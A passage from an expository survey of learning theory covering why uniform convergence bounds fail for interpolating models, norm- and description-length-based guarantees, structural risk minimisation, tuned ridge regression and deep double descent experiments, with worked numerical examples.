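Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which neither a better norm nor a better description of the solutions that training selects helps guarantee low test error, as long as the argument uses uniform convergence in its usual two-sided form. That form limits how far training and test error can differ in either direction.

Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, and its label y is 1 or −1. The signal coordinates equal 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n and n is the number of training examples. The noise coordinates are Gaussian, with total variance 32. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each example, which adds y times the input to the weights. Suppose n is 1,000 and D is one million.

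1. The signal weights add up to 2nu, so on any input the signal contributes 2nu·2yu = 4y to the output, which is 4 in the direction of the correct label.
2. The noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its label. On a new input, this sum contributes a random number with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier is wrong only when this number outweighs the 4, about once in 25,000 inputs.
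3. On a training input, the noise weights contain that input's own noise, which contributes about 32 in the correct direction. The output is about 36, so the training error is zero.
4. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the signal and the label. The contribution of 32 changes sign, the output becomes about −28 in the direction of the label, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

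The reversed sample is as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of unlikely samples, but the excluded samples must be the same for all classifiers. If their total probability is at most a quarter, some sample and its reversed version both remain. The classifier trained on that sample has 100% error on the reversed version and a true error close to zero, so the bound on the difference must be close to 100%. This remains true even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with tiny test errors.

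The weights in this problem have a squared norm of 36n, which grows with the sample size as in the MNIST experiment. If we scale them so that the training outputs are 1, the margin theorem that Lee and Cherkassky rely on limits the VC dimension to about 0.89n, so the bound is useless however much data we collect.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network on data with no noise coordinates. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units to tell which sphere an input came from, using n examples, with n between about 4,000 and 65,000. Its test error fell like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which gives a sample with the same distribution, and the network got all of these points wrong. Pictures showed that the decision boundary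 bulged around each training point far enough to enclose the nearest part of the other sphere, but usually ran between the spheres around new points. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small irregularities near the training data, which prevent uniform convergence without harming predictions much.

Uniform convergence can fail here without contradicting Vapnik's theorem, which makes it a necessary condition for ERM to work. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the condition is necessary for a class to be learnable, but need not account for the success of one algorithm on one distribution. The theorem also doesn't apply to the example, because the number of noise coordinates has to grow with n, so there is no fixed class.

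The construction's weakness is that it makes a good classifier look bad on the reversed sample, whereas a guarantee of low test error only has to exclude bad classifiers that look good. The argument would therefore not apply to a bound on test error minus training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but reply that existing proofs bound the difference in both directions. They also show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one direction, become nearly vacuous in their examples.

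### Bounds that use only the learned model

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, asked instead what can guarantee that an interpolating model predicts well. They consider any bound on excess risk that depends only on the learned predictor, the number of examples and the confidence level. This includes any bound based on the norm of the weights, however it is proved. They require the bound to hold for all distributions of a fixed scale without heavy tails, and to worsen by at most a constant factor when the number of examples grows by up to a factor of two.

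Every such bound must sometimes be very loose. For some problems with Gaussian inputs, the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to a constant, but for most values of the sample size n, the bound stays above a fixed positive number on at least half of all samples.

The proof compares two situations that lead to the same learned predictors. In one, the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with one strong direction and about n² very weak ones, where overfitting is benign. In the other, all training and test inputs come from a finite pool drawn from that distribution. Suppose the pool has 2,000 inputs and we draw 1,000 training examples from it. About 30% of the pool appears exactly once in the training set. The model memorises one noisy label for each of these inputs, which adds s² to the expected squared error when the input comes up again in testing.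 The excess risk is therefore at least 0.3s², however many weak directions there are.

When an input occurs several times in the training set, the minimum-norm solution depends on its labels only through their average. Bartlett and Long use this to adjust the label noise and sample size in the Gaussian case so that the learned predictor has the same distribution as it does for the pool. The bound is evaluated on the learned predictor, so since it must be large for the pool, it is also large for the Gaussian inputs, where the true excess risk is nearly zero.

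This rules out a universal guarantee from the norm alone, but a bound that assumes something about the inputs or uses the training error is still possible. In the pool, repeated inputs have conflicting labels, so no predictor fits the sample exactly, and we can tell from the training error which situation we are in.

### Uniform convergence for a different predictor

Mikhail Belkin said in a 2019 talk that there were no uniform bounds tight enough to explain interpolation, "and no reason they should exist". The replies to Belkin, and to Nagarajan and Kolter, each relax the usual notion of uniform convergence.

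Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, change the predictor. They agree that the usual notion fails for minimum-norm regression, and prove that no class containing the learned solution with probability above two thirds has a two-sided gap that shrinks to zero. They then introduce a surrogate, a second predictor that resembles the learned one but has less complicated dependence on the data. For regression, the surrogate is the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. The test error of the learned model is the sum of three parts:

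- the surrogate's training error,
- the gap between the surrogate's test and training errors, and
- the difference between the two models' test errors.

In the example with ten strong directions, 1,000 training examples, signal strength 4 and noise variance 1, the parts are on average 1, 0.034 and 0.009, for a total of 1.043. The 1 comes from noise in the training labels, which the surrogate does not fit. The 0.034 is the bias and the 0.009 is the variance. Uniform convergence over the possible surrogates is needed only for the 0.034, and the gap for that class shrinks to zero when overfitting is benign. In the isotropic example with two parameters per example, the parts are 1, 2 and 1, and the second does not shrink with more data at the same g.

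Negrea and colleagues also construct surrogates for problems without label noise, by discarding part of the data. In one example the inputs are strings of bits, and the learned classifier is wrong only on a training input with every bit flipped, such as 0110 for 1001. It almost never errs on new inputs but misclassifies the whole flipped training set. The surrogate redraws the first k bits of each training input at random and averages over the results. With strings of 100 bits, 1,000 examples and k = 30, their bound on the classifier's error is about 0.001%.

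The surrogate for regression is a tool for proofs, because computing it requires knowing the noise. Bounding the third part also requires the same direct analysis of the minimum-norm solution that Bartlett and colleagues used for benign overfitting. The uniform bound on the middle part is loose as well. In our example it is about 1.4 before constants, while the true value is 0.034. Danica Sutherland, who co-wrote both of the replies discussed next, calls the approach "Nice, but not really the same thing" in the slides for UBC's *Does any of this stuff even work?* (2022). The approach's conclusion covers only one particular solution, so we don't learn what happens to other exact fits with small weights.

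### Uniform convergence over exact fits

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, keep the learned predictor but consider a narrower class of predictors. Their setting has a fixed number of signal features, each with variance one, and a huge number of junk features that do not affect the labels and have total variance λ. The junk features act as a ridge penalty of λ, like the million weak directions in the earlier example, where λ is 100. Overfitting is therefore benign if λ grows more slowly than n.

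Among all weights up to the norm of the learned solution, the largest gap between training and test error goes to infinity as n grows. Memorising the noise requires a squared norm of about s²n/λ. Some weight vectors of that length point along directions where the sample misestimates the variance of the inputs, and this estimation error shrinks only like √(λ/n). The gap grows like the squared norm times the estimation error, which is of order √(n/λ).

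The two-sided version still fails if the class contains only typical outputs of the algorithm. This is easy to show when the labels are pure noise. Reversing the sign of every training input gives an equally likely sample and reverses the sign of the minimum-norm weights. On the original sample, these reversed weights predict −y where the label is y, so they miss by 2y and have a training error of 4s², while their test error is close to s². The gap is 3s², but showing that overfitting is benign would require a bound that tends to s². A similar argument applies to any exact fitting method that treats the junk features symmetrically.

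Zhou and colleagues then consider only the predictors in the class that fit the sample exactly. This subset depends on the data, which the strict definition does not allow, but learning theory has used such subsets since the work of Vapnik (1982) and Valiant (1984) on problems without noise. Zhou and colleagues prove that, among exact fits whose norm is at most a times the smallest possible, the worst test error tends to a²s². An exact fit with a norm 10% above the minimum thus has a test error of at most 1.21s² in the limit. The result matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact minimum.

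Low test error requires both a small weight norm and a good fit to the training data. The zero vector has the smallest norm but predicts zero for every input, and the weights (10, −8) in the earlier example with one training point fit exactly but make large errors on new inputs.

A proof of benign overfitting has to get the constant in such a bound exactly right, because a bound of twice s² would also allow the tempered overfitting of one-nearest-neighbour prediction. An older bound of the same form, by Srebro and co-workers, had a factor of 200,000 times the cube of log n.

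### A bound through the Gaussian width

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, by Frederic Koehler and colleagues, extends the result from junk features to Gaussian inputs with any covariance. It measures complexity by the Gaussian width of a class of weight vectors. This is the largest inner product between any vector in the class and a random vector H with independent standard Gaussian entries, averaged over draws of H. If the input directions have unequal variances, we first multiply each weight by the standard deviation along its direction.

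The bound limits the test error of every exact fit in the class to about W²/n, where W is the width.

1. Let v be the difference between a predictor's weights and the true weights, scaled in the same way. The test error is ‖v‖² + s².
2. Fitting n noisy labels exactly imposes n conditions on v, which involve a whole table of random Gaussian numbers. A comparison theorem due to Yehoram Gordon lets us replace the table by the single vector H. Up to small corrections, the class contains an exact fit with difference v only if n(‖v‖² + s²) ≤ (H·v)².
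3. The left side is n times the test error. The right side is at most about W², since the true weights contribute little to H·v.

In a class with a small width, no weight vector can line up with a random direction well enough to fit n noisy labels and also have a large test error. For all weights with a squared norm of at most B², the width satisfies W² ≤ B² × (total variance of the inputs). The bound becomes

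test error ≤ B² × (total variance) / n,

apart from a correction that vanishes as n grows.

In the example with ten strong directions, the squared norm of the minimum-norm solution is about 13.5 and the total variance is 110. The bound is then 1.49 for a true test error of 1.043, whereas always predicting zero gives 5. Koehler and colleagues also bound the norm itself. If the weak directions have total variance T and an effective rank much larger than n, an exact fit exists with a norm of at most about ‖θ‖ + s√(n/T), where θ denotes the true weights. Putting this into the bound, and treating the strong directions separately, gives a test error of at most about

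(s + ‖θ‖√(T/n))².

This approaches s² if both T and the number of strong directions are small compared with n, which recovers Bartlett and colleagues' conditions for benign overfitting. This result is slightly more general because only the weak directions count towards T.

The corrections are large at realistic sample sizes. The proved constant is 66, and with ten strong directions the refined version of the theorem applies only when there are at least about 80,000 examples. The calculation above for 1,000 examples includes only the leading term of the bound, so it is not a guarantee.

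Koehler and colleagues apply the same bound to solutions with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tend to use few features. They again find benign overfitting with junk features, but only if the logarithm of the number of features is much larger than n. With 1,000 examples, even a logarithm equal to n requires more than 10⁴³⁴ features. Whether a norm is useful thus depends on how much it must grow for the model to fit noise.

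The theorem is compatible with Bartlett and Long's result. It applies only to exact fits with Gaussian inputs, so it need not hold when the inputs come from a finite pool, and it bounds the test error instead of the excess risk.

### Three exact fits to the same data

For the isotropic example, the total variance is p, so the leading term of the bound is g times the squared norm, or r² + s²g/(g − 1). At 1.1, 2, 4 and 10 parameters per example, this is 15, 6, 5.33 and 5.11, while the true test errors are 11.4, 4, 4.33 and 4.71. These same values made the earlier guarantee based on the fat-shattering dimension vacuous, but they are much more informative as a limit on test error. They exceed the true error by exactly r²/g, the part of the signal that the model captures. But the bound never falls below 5, the test error of always predicting zero, so it cannot show that any of these models has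 learned something.

Adding different vectors to the minimum-norm solution shows that the norm does not determine the test error. With two parameters per example, the part of the true weights that this solution misses has a squared length of 2 and is perpendicular to every training input, so adding or subtracting it leaves all the training predictions unchanged.

| Exact fit | Squared norm | Excess risk |
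|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm solution | 3 | 3 |
| Missing part added | 5 | 1 |
| Missing part subtracted | 5 | 9 |

The second row shows the exact fit with the lowest test error. Computing it requires knowing the true weights, but Zhou and colleagues use it as a tool in their proofs. The third row has the same norm, training error and data as the second, but nine times the excess risk. For a squared norm of 5, the bound on test error is 10. The third fit has a test error of exactly 10, so no tighter bound based on these quantities is possible here.

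The norm therefore bounds the test error of the worst exact fit only in combination with the number of examples, the total variance of the inputs and the assumption that the inputs are Gaussian. The bound is close to the noise level when the signal lies in a few strong directions and many weak directions let the model fit the noise with small weights. In the isotropic example, the bound is not close to the noise level because the weights lose signal as they shrink. Koehler and colleagues expect the bound to hold for other input distributions, but the central step of their proof uses the Gaussian assumption, and they leave the case of deep networks open.

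## Whether structural risk minimisation can choose a model with zero training error

Koehler and colleagues bound the test error of exact fits with small weights, but they assume that we want an exact fit. Structural risk minimisation (SRM) makes that choice from the data by weighing training error against complexity. If SRM can select a model past the interpolation threshold, the second descent lies within Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory; otherwise, large models succeed for reasons outside it.

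### The rule and its guarantee

A general form of the rule for classification appears in Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. Before seeing any data, we choose a list of subclasses, each with a finite VC dimension hₖ, and give each subclass a weight wₖ, so that the weights add up to at most 1. For polynomials ordered by degree, the weights could be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With n examples and an accepted failure probability of η, the penalty for the k-th subclass is, up to a constant factor,

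√( [hₖ + ln(1/wₖ) + ln(1/η)] / n ).

Each function's penalty is the smallest penalty among the subclasses that contain it. SRM selects the function with the smallest sum of training error and penalty.

With probability at least 1 − η, the test error of the selected function is at most that sum, and also at most the test error of any other function on the list plus twice that function's penalty. For example, if a function on the list has a test error of 5% and a penalty of 3%, the selected function has a test error of at most 11%. We don't need to know in advance which subclass contains that function.

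The guarantee for structural risk minimisation (SRM) requires us to fix the list of subclasses and their weights before seeing the data. Suppose we instead fit a high-degree polynomial exactly to the sample, then add a subclass containing only that polynomial. Its training error is zero and its penalty is tiny, so SRM would select it. The guarantee doesn't cover this procedure, because it limits how often the error bound fails over repeated samples when the list stays fixed, and here the list changes with every sample.

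The SRM guarantee holds whichever list of subclasses we use, so it gives no basis for choosing one. We can order functions by number of parameters, norm or description length, and whether SRM can reach the second descent depends on this choice. If we order the subclasses by parameter count, the penalty keeps rising past the interpolation threshold.

### When an exact fit wins

SRM can choose a model with zero training error. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the penalty is the one from Vapnik's bound in the first section. The best model in a subclass of VC dimension 10 gets 20% of the examples wrong, and the best in a subclass of VC dimension 100 gets none wrong. The penalties are about 0.09 and 0.25, so training error plus penalty is about 0.29 for the smaller subclass and 0.25 for the larger, and SRM chooses the model with zero training error. If the smaller subclass had a training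 error below about 16%, SRM would choose that subclass instead.

When many functions fit the training data exactly, they all have the same training error, so structural risk minimisation (SRM) ranks them by its complexity penalty alone. If the subclasses are ordered by the norm of the weights, SRM selects the exact fit with the smallest norm. The hard-margin SVM, which allows no training output on the wrong side of the margin, does this for classifiers. Lee and Cherkassky use this reasoning to treat the second descent as a form of SRM. They order the exact fits by squared norm, and these fits form what Vapnik calls an equivalence class, a set of functions with equal training error.

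This is SRM applied after we have decided to fit exactly. The full rule would also compare the best exact fit with functions that make some errors. The soft-margin SVM makes that comparison through a setting, C, that determines how heavily each margin violation is penalised. Lee and Cherkassky kept C at 64 in all their SVM runs, so their SVMs could leave some images on the wrong side of the margin. With noisy labels, the best small models beat the large ones in their experiments. Their bound followed the test error closely at each noise level, so choosing the model with the lowest bound should also have led to a small model in those runs.

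### Structures that depend on the data

Ordering classifiers by margin breaks the requirement that we fix the subclasses in advance, because the same function can belong to different subclasses for different samples. For example, the rule that outputs 1 when a number exceeds 3 has a margin of 1 if the nearest training inputs are 2 and 4, but 0.1 if they are 2.9 and 3.1.

John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony solved this problem in a 1998 paper, *Structural Risk Minimization over Data-Dependent Hierarchies*, by fixing a scoring rule instead of the subclasses. The rule, which they call a luckiness function, assigns a number to each pair of a function and a set of inputs. The margin is one example. For a function with no training errors, the argument goes roughly as follows.

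1. Imagine a second sample of n examples from the same distribution. If a function with a test error of e makes no mistakes on the training sample, it will usually make about en mistakes on the second one.
2. Pool the 2n examples. Every way of dividing the pool into two halves is equally likely. The probability that all of a function's k mistakes fall in the second half is at most 2⁻ᵏ.
3. Count the labellings of the pool that functions at least as lucky as the chosen one can produce. If there are 2ᵈ, the probability that any of them hides k mistakes in this way is at most 2ᵈ⁻ᵏ.
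4. This limits the test error to roughly 2(d + log₂(2/η))/n. With d = 50, 1,000 examples and η = 0.05, the limit is about 11%.

The number d must hold for the whole pool, but we see only half of it. The score on the training inputs must therefore limit, with high probability, the number of labellings on the pool. Margins satisfy this condition. If all inputs lie within radius R and the margin is m, then d depends on R²/m² and hardly at all on the number of features. We can fix a list of values of d in advance and give each a share of η, as in ordinary SRM.

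This gives the hard-margin SVM a valid guarantee and justifies measuring the radius and the margin on the training data, but it doesn't make the ratio R²/m² small. In Lee and Cherkassky's experiments, the radius was the quantity most in doubt, and the theorem would use its true value.

### What label noise does to the sum

Suppose a fraction q of two-class labels is flipped at random. As we saw with the random-label experiments, no valid error bound for an exact fit can then be below q, and because the training error is zero, the penalty must be at least q. A simple subclass that contains the best rule has a training error close to q and a penalty that shrinks to zero as the data grow. SRM can therefore prefer the exact fit only if the exact fit's penalty exceeds q by less than the simple subclass's small penalty.

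VC penalties are far too large for this, as a counting argument shows. Recording which labels flipped takes about H(q) bits per example, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

For q = 10% this is 0.469 bits. There are about 2^(nH(q)) typical patterns of flips, and a subclass that usually contains an exact fit must be able to produce most of them. A class of VC dimension h can produce at most 2^(nH(h/n)) labellings when h is below n/2, so h must be at least about qn. With h = qn, the penalty in Vapnik's bound is

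√( q(ln(2/q) + 1) ),

which is 0.63 at 10% noise and 0.25 at 1% noise. Always predicting the more common label has a training error of at most 0.5 and almost no penalty, so at 10% noise SRM would rather guess than fit exactly. The sharper bound for zero training error doesn't rescue the exact fit. With Lee and Cherkassky's constants of 3 and 1, it gives 0.99 at 10% noise. Even with both constants at 1 it would give 0.33, compared with a sum near 0.10 for a good simple rule.

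Bounds with the correct constant, like that of Koehler and colleagues for Gaussian inputs, can approach the noise level. Among guarantees that use only the training data, only bounds of this kind could lead SRM to choose a model that fits noisy labels exactly on large samples.

### Tuned ridge regression

Each value of the ridge penalty λ corresponds to a limit on the norm of the weights, so choosing λ means choosing a subclass in a structure ordered by norm. If we choose λ by test error instead of by a bound, we can find the best trade-off between training error and norm without relying on loose VC penalties.

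Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that, for isotropic Gaussian inputs, the best penalty is λ = ps²/r², where p is the number of features, s² the noise variance and r² the signal strength. This value doesn't depend on the number of examples. With this penalty, the expected test error never rises as examples are added, for any true weight vector and any finite size. They prove a similar result for model size, where each model is fitted to a random projection of the inputs and larger models keep more dimensions, so the peak disappears in both cases.

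The running example has 100 examples, 200 features, signal strength 4 and noise variance 1, so the best ridge penalty is 200 × 1/4 = 50. The table covers ridge regression with penalties from zero to infinity, using large-sample formulas.

| Penalty λ | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum-norm interpolator) | 0 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 2.75 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 2.56 |
| 200 | 1.20 | 2.80 |
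| Infinite (always predict zero) | 5 | 4.00 |

The best ridge fit has an excess risk of 2.56, compared with 3 for the interpolator, and leaves a training error of 0.28, a little over a quarter of the noise variance.

With the best penalty, the training error times the test error equals s⁴ in this example, whatever the number of parameters per training example. At g = 2, the product is 0.28 × 3.56 ≈ 1. The best penalty therefore gives zero training error only when the labels contain no noise.

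Nakkiran and colleagues also found that tuned penalties removed the peak in models that don't meet the theorem's assumptions. They tested random ReLU features on 500 images of clothing, and five-layer convolutional networks of varying width on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The networks' test error with the best weight decay fell almost steadily as width increased, though no single weight decay was best at all widths.

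Even with the best ridge penalty, expected test error can rise as training examples are added. In one counterexample, the input is one direction with label 1 in 98% of cases, and otherwise a perpendicular direction with label 20 or −20 at random. The expected test error of the best ridge fit is below 8.157 with one example and above 8.179 with two. The same penalty applies to both the clean direction and the very noisy one. This counterexample doesn't settle whether interpolation could ever beat the tuned fit.

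### Interpolation as a vanishing penalty

The first row of the table is the limit of the others as λ shrinks to zero. For the earlier example with one input (1, 1) and label 2, ridge regression sets both weights to 2/(2 + λ), which is 0.67 for λ = 1 and 0.995 for λ = 0.01. The limit is the minimum-norm solution (1, 1). *The Nuclear Route* (2025) describes the same behaviour for networks with quadratic units. As the penalty vanishes, the loss first forces an exact fit, and the penalty then determines which exact fit is chosen. With noisy labels, this works only if an exact fit exists.

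An interpolator is therefore the limit of a regularised model as λ goes to zero. In the running example, the excess risk starts to fall as soon as λ rises above zero. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) proves a similar result for a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. With noisy labels, an exact fit gives a higher error than stopping short of one.

### The shortest program that fits the data

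*Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) works out precisely how much exact fitting increases test error when complexity is measured by description length. Its learner returns the shortest program that reproduces every training label. An SRM rule with the same measure of complexity would balance the program's length against its training error, and its test error would approach that of the best computable rule.

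If the best rule is wrong on a fraction q of labels because of random flips, the test error of the shortest exact program approaches

2q(1 − q).

At 10% noise the limiting error is 18%, compared with 10% for SRM. One-nearest-neighbour classification has the same 18% limit. Mallinar and colleagues call this kind of overfitting tempered.

The shortest way to store noise also harms predictions on new inputs. Take 50,000 examples with 5,000 flipped labels. A program could state the good rule and then list the 5,000 exceptions. At 32 bits per input, the list takes 160,000 bits. This program would be almost harmless, because new inputs rarely match the list. A shorter program combines the good rule with a pseudo-random function that outputs 1 on about 10% of inputs, and flips the rule's prediction wherever the output is 1. Among about 2^23,000 such functions, one will probably output 1 on exactly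 the flipped examples. Specifying that function takes about 23,000 bits, far fewer than the list. On new inputs the function still flips 10% of predictions at random, so the program is wrong when either the label or the prediction is flipped but not both, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

When errors aren't purely random flips, Manoj and Srebro prove an upper limit of 1 − 2^(−H(q)), or about 28% for q = 10%. They don't know whether any data source reaches this limit. Their proof uses a program that would take an astronomical time to run, so it doesn't cover the smallest neural network that fits the data. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) studies that case.

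### From no penalty to a full one

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, extended the analysis to every penalty strength and to any prior over a countable list of functions. Their rule selects the function h that minimises

λ × log₂(1/P(h)) + n × H(training error),

among functions with a training error of at most one half. The log term is the length of the function's description under the prior P. The other term is roughly the number of bits needed to list its training errors. With λ = 1, the sum is the total length of a two-part message that conveys the labels. As λ goes to zero, the rule becomes interpolation by the shortest description. SRM corresponds to a λ that grows roughly like √n.

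Let q be the test error of a good function that has a fixed prior probability. Zhu and Srebro find the worst possible limit of the learner's test error, over all priors and data sources. For λ between 0 and 1 it is

1 − 2^(−H(q)/λ).

For λ above 1, the limit is the value e at which the minimum of λ × KL(p‖e) + H(p), over all p up to one half, equals H(q). KL(p‖e) is the divergence, in bits, between coins that land heads with probabilities p and e. For λ = 2, the condition simplifies to e² + (1 − e)² = 2^(−H(q)). The table gives the limits for q = 10%.

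| Penalty strength λ | Worst-case limit of test error |
|---|---|
| Shrinking to 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% |
| Growing like √n | 10% |
| More than 10n | 50% |

The formula for small λ comes from a construction in which the prior covers one good function, with test error q, and an infinite list of bad functions, each with test error e, that make their mistakes independently. One of the first (1/(1 − e))ⁿ or so bad functions fits all n training labels by chance. Describing it takes about n log₂(1/(1 − e)) bits, while listing the good function's errors takes nH(q) bits. With 1,000 examples, q = 10%, e = 25% and λ = 1, the bad function takes about 415 bits and the good one about 469, so the rule selects the bad function.

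A strong enough penalty prevents this. The test error approaches q whenever λ grows without limit but more slowly than n/log n. In the finite-sample guarantee, the best λ is √(n/(L + log₂ n)) up to constants, where L is the length of the good function in bits. For 10,000 examples and a 100-bit function, this formula gives about 9. A λ above 10n is too strong, because the prior can then outweigh any amount of evidence.

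The worst-case error for λ near zero is 100%, but the shortest program that fits the data exactly never does worse than about 28% when the best rule is wrong 10% of the time. The prior explains the difference. Programs can store random flips in about nH(q) bits, so a bad function that happens to fit the data has no advantage over the good rule with its noise added. An arbitrary prior may have no such compact way to store noise. The worst cases also require errors that depend on the input in an unfavourable way. If the noise is purely random flips, λ = 1 already reaches an error of q as n grows for each fixed prior and source, though not at a uniform rate.

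### Does the argument for simplicity cover interpolating models?

The practical advice in SRM is to accept some training error in exchange for a simpler model. Sterkenburg argues that this preference for simplicity has a genuine justification. The argument has two premises:

1. To obtain SRM's guarantees for a complex class, one must trade fit for simplicity.
2. One should aim for those guarantees.

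We choose the structure ourselves, so the guarantee seems to favour simplicity only if the truth happens to be simple in the way we chose. The philosopher John Norton has argued that talk of simplicity in induction merely stands in for background facts of this kind. Sterkenburg replies that preferring simplicity is worthwhile even if we doubt that the truth is simple. Suppose there are 100 nested subclasses with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. If the best function is in the 25th subclass, SRM's penalty is a little over half the penalty for ERM on the largest class. If it is in the 100th, SRM's penalty is about 2% larger than ERM's. The possible gain is therefore much larger than the possible loss. We can also usually tell which case we are in from the subclass SRM selects and the training error there.

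Sterkenburg supports the first premise by proving that ERM can't match SRM's guarantees on any class of infinite VC dimension. For every large enough n, there is a distribution on 2n inputs on which a fixed reference function is right two thirds of the time. Most inputs in a sample of n appear only once, and about a third of those have labels that differ from the reference function's, which ERM has to reproduce. With probability above 1/45, ERM's test error exceeds the reference function's by at least 1/48. The theorem holds however ERM breaks ties, so it also covers ERM that picks the exact fit with the smallest norm.

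The margin is only two percentage points, but it doesn't shrink as n grows. The distribution resembles the finite pool that Bartlett and Long used against norm-based bounds. The result is consistent with benign overfitting because benign overfitting needs inputs with many low-variance directions, while a guarantee for every distribution also has to cover small pools of repeated inputs.

A defender of interpolation can reject the second premise, since the guarantees hold for all distributions and someone who trains a large network may only want good performance on images. Sterkenburg acknowledges that current practice includes "extremely complex classes and no regularization", leaves the appraisal of that practice to later work, and makes no claim about early stopping or dropout. On this reading, the argument supports SRM as a strategy for a learner who knows little about the data, and it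 neither predicts nor rules out the second descent. The minimum-norm interpolator partly follows SRM because it selects the simplest exact fit, but it doesn't accept any training error to get a simpler model.

### When the two agree

Structural risk minimisation (SRM) agrees most clearly with exact fitting when the labels have no noise. If one subclass contains the true rule and every smaller subclass has an error above some fixed positive amount, then with enough data the penalty for the subclass with the true rule falls below the training error of the smaller ones, and SRM chooses a model with zero training error.

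Some noise is harmless too. Suppose that 20% of inputs have labels decided by a fair coin, and the rest follow a simple rule. The best possible error is 10%, and the shortest exact program also approaches 10%, because any prediction on the coin-flip inputs is wrong half the time. If the 10% error is instead spread evenly over all inputs, the program's error is 18%.

In the earlier example with ten strong directions and a million weak ones, now with noise in every label, the weak directions already act as a ridge penalty of 100, which is larger than the best penalty. Adding a further penalty of 50 raises the excess risk from 0.043 to about 0.08. The best non-negative value of the added penalty λ is zero, so the tuned model interpolates. This is the only one of these examples in which trading fit for a smaller norm leads to an exact fit of noisy labels. A structure that included regression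 on the ten strong directions alone would still do better, with an excess risk of 0.010.

Methods with and without a penalty can also agree because neither learns much. *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) analyses kernel methods in high dimension d and finds that, for very rough target functions, the error shrinks at the same rate with the best penalty, no penalty, or any penalty in between. In one case with about d^0.9 examples, the excess risk falls like d^−0.05, which is a factor of only 2 for a million dimensions.

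The excess risk of an exact fit also depends on which measure of complexity it minimises. On pure noise with isotropic inputs and 1,000 features per example, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights has an excess risk of about 0.001 s². For the smallest sum of absolute weights, *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (2026) derives an excess risk of order s²/log(p/n), which is about 0.14 s² before constants. Choosing by smoothness in a fixed dimension is worse still, since Karhadkar and colleagues showed that the excess risk of exact fits that are nearly as smooth as possible never vanishes.

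In practice, people rarely compute SRM penalties. They train several models and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Each trained model is then a fixed function, so its complexity doesn't affect how accurately the held-out data measure its error. With 10,000 held-out examples and 100 candidates, all the held-out error rates are within about two percentage points of the true ones with 95% confidence. This procedure will choose a model that fits noisy labels exactly whenever that model predicts clearly better than the other candidates. It requires keeping some data out of training, and it doesn't explain why the chosen model predicts well.

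## Whether any of the measures works for deep networks

Almost every exact result so far assumes fixed features, but a deep network changes its features as it trains. Researchers therefore mostly rely on experiments to test the measures on deep networks. They train many networks, compute a measure for each one, and check whether the measure rises and falls with the test error.

### Double descent in width, training time and data

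Belkin and colleagues had found double descent in only one kind of neural network, with a single hidden layer. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for it in architectures that people were using, by varying the width of ResNet18 (an 18-layer image classifier), a five-layer convolutional network and a six-layer Transformer for translation. In the ResNets, the four blocks of layers had k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, and k = 64 gives the standard ResNet18. The ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs without early stopping, so any network large enough to fit its training data had time to do so.

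The peak was clearest when the labels were noisy. In their opening experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label that stayed the same throughout training. As the ResNets grew wider, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which they could just fit the labels, and fell again. Without added noise, the peak on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau, but both kinds of image network still had a peak on CIFAR-100. The Transformers also had a peak without added noise.

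Nakkiran and colleagues therefore doubt that randomness in the labels is essential. Suppose the wrong labels came from a fixed pseudorandom formula that no network of this kind could learn. The best possible predictor would make no errors, because the formula is fixed, but the networks would behave exactly as they do with random noise. On this view, label noise is a proxy for any part of the target that the networks can't express. Similarly, in the regression on random mixtures of features, the signal missing from a small model acted as noise.

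Test error could also descend twice within one training run. With 20% label noise, the test error of a wide ResNet fell, rose as the network came close to fitting all the labels, and then fell again. A medium-sized network that could only just fit the data by the end of training had a U-shaped curve, so stopping its training early gave a lower error. The test error of the smallest networks kept falling.

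Adding data moved the peak in test error towards larger models, which could make a given model worse. Transformers of some sizes had a higher test loss when trained on 18,000 examples than when trained on 4,000. Convolutional networks within a range of widths did no better on CIFAR-10 with four times as much data.

### The largest sample that training can fit

Counting parameters no longer locates the peak in these experiments. Multiplying the number of examples by the number of classes gives a threshold of 500,000 parameters for CIFAR-10, whatever the labels are, but label noise moved the peak to wider networks.

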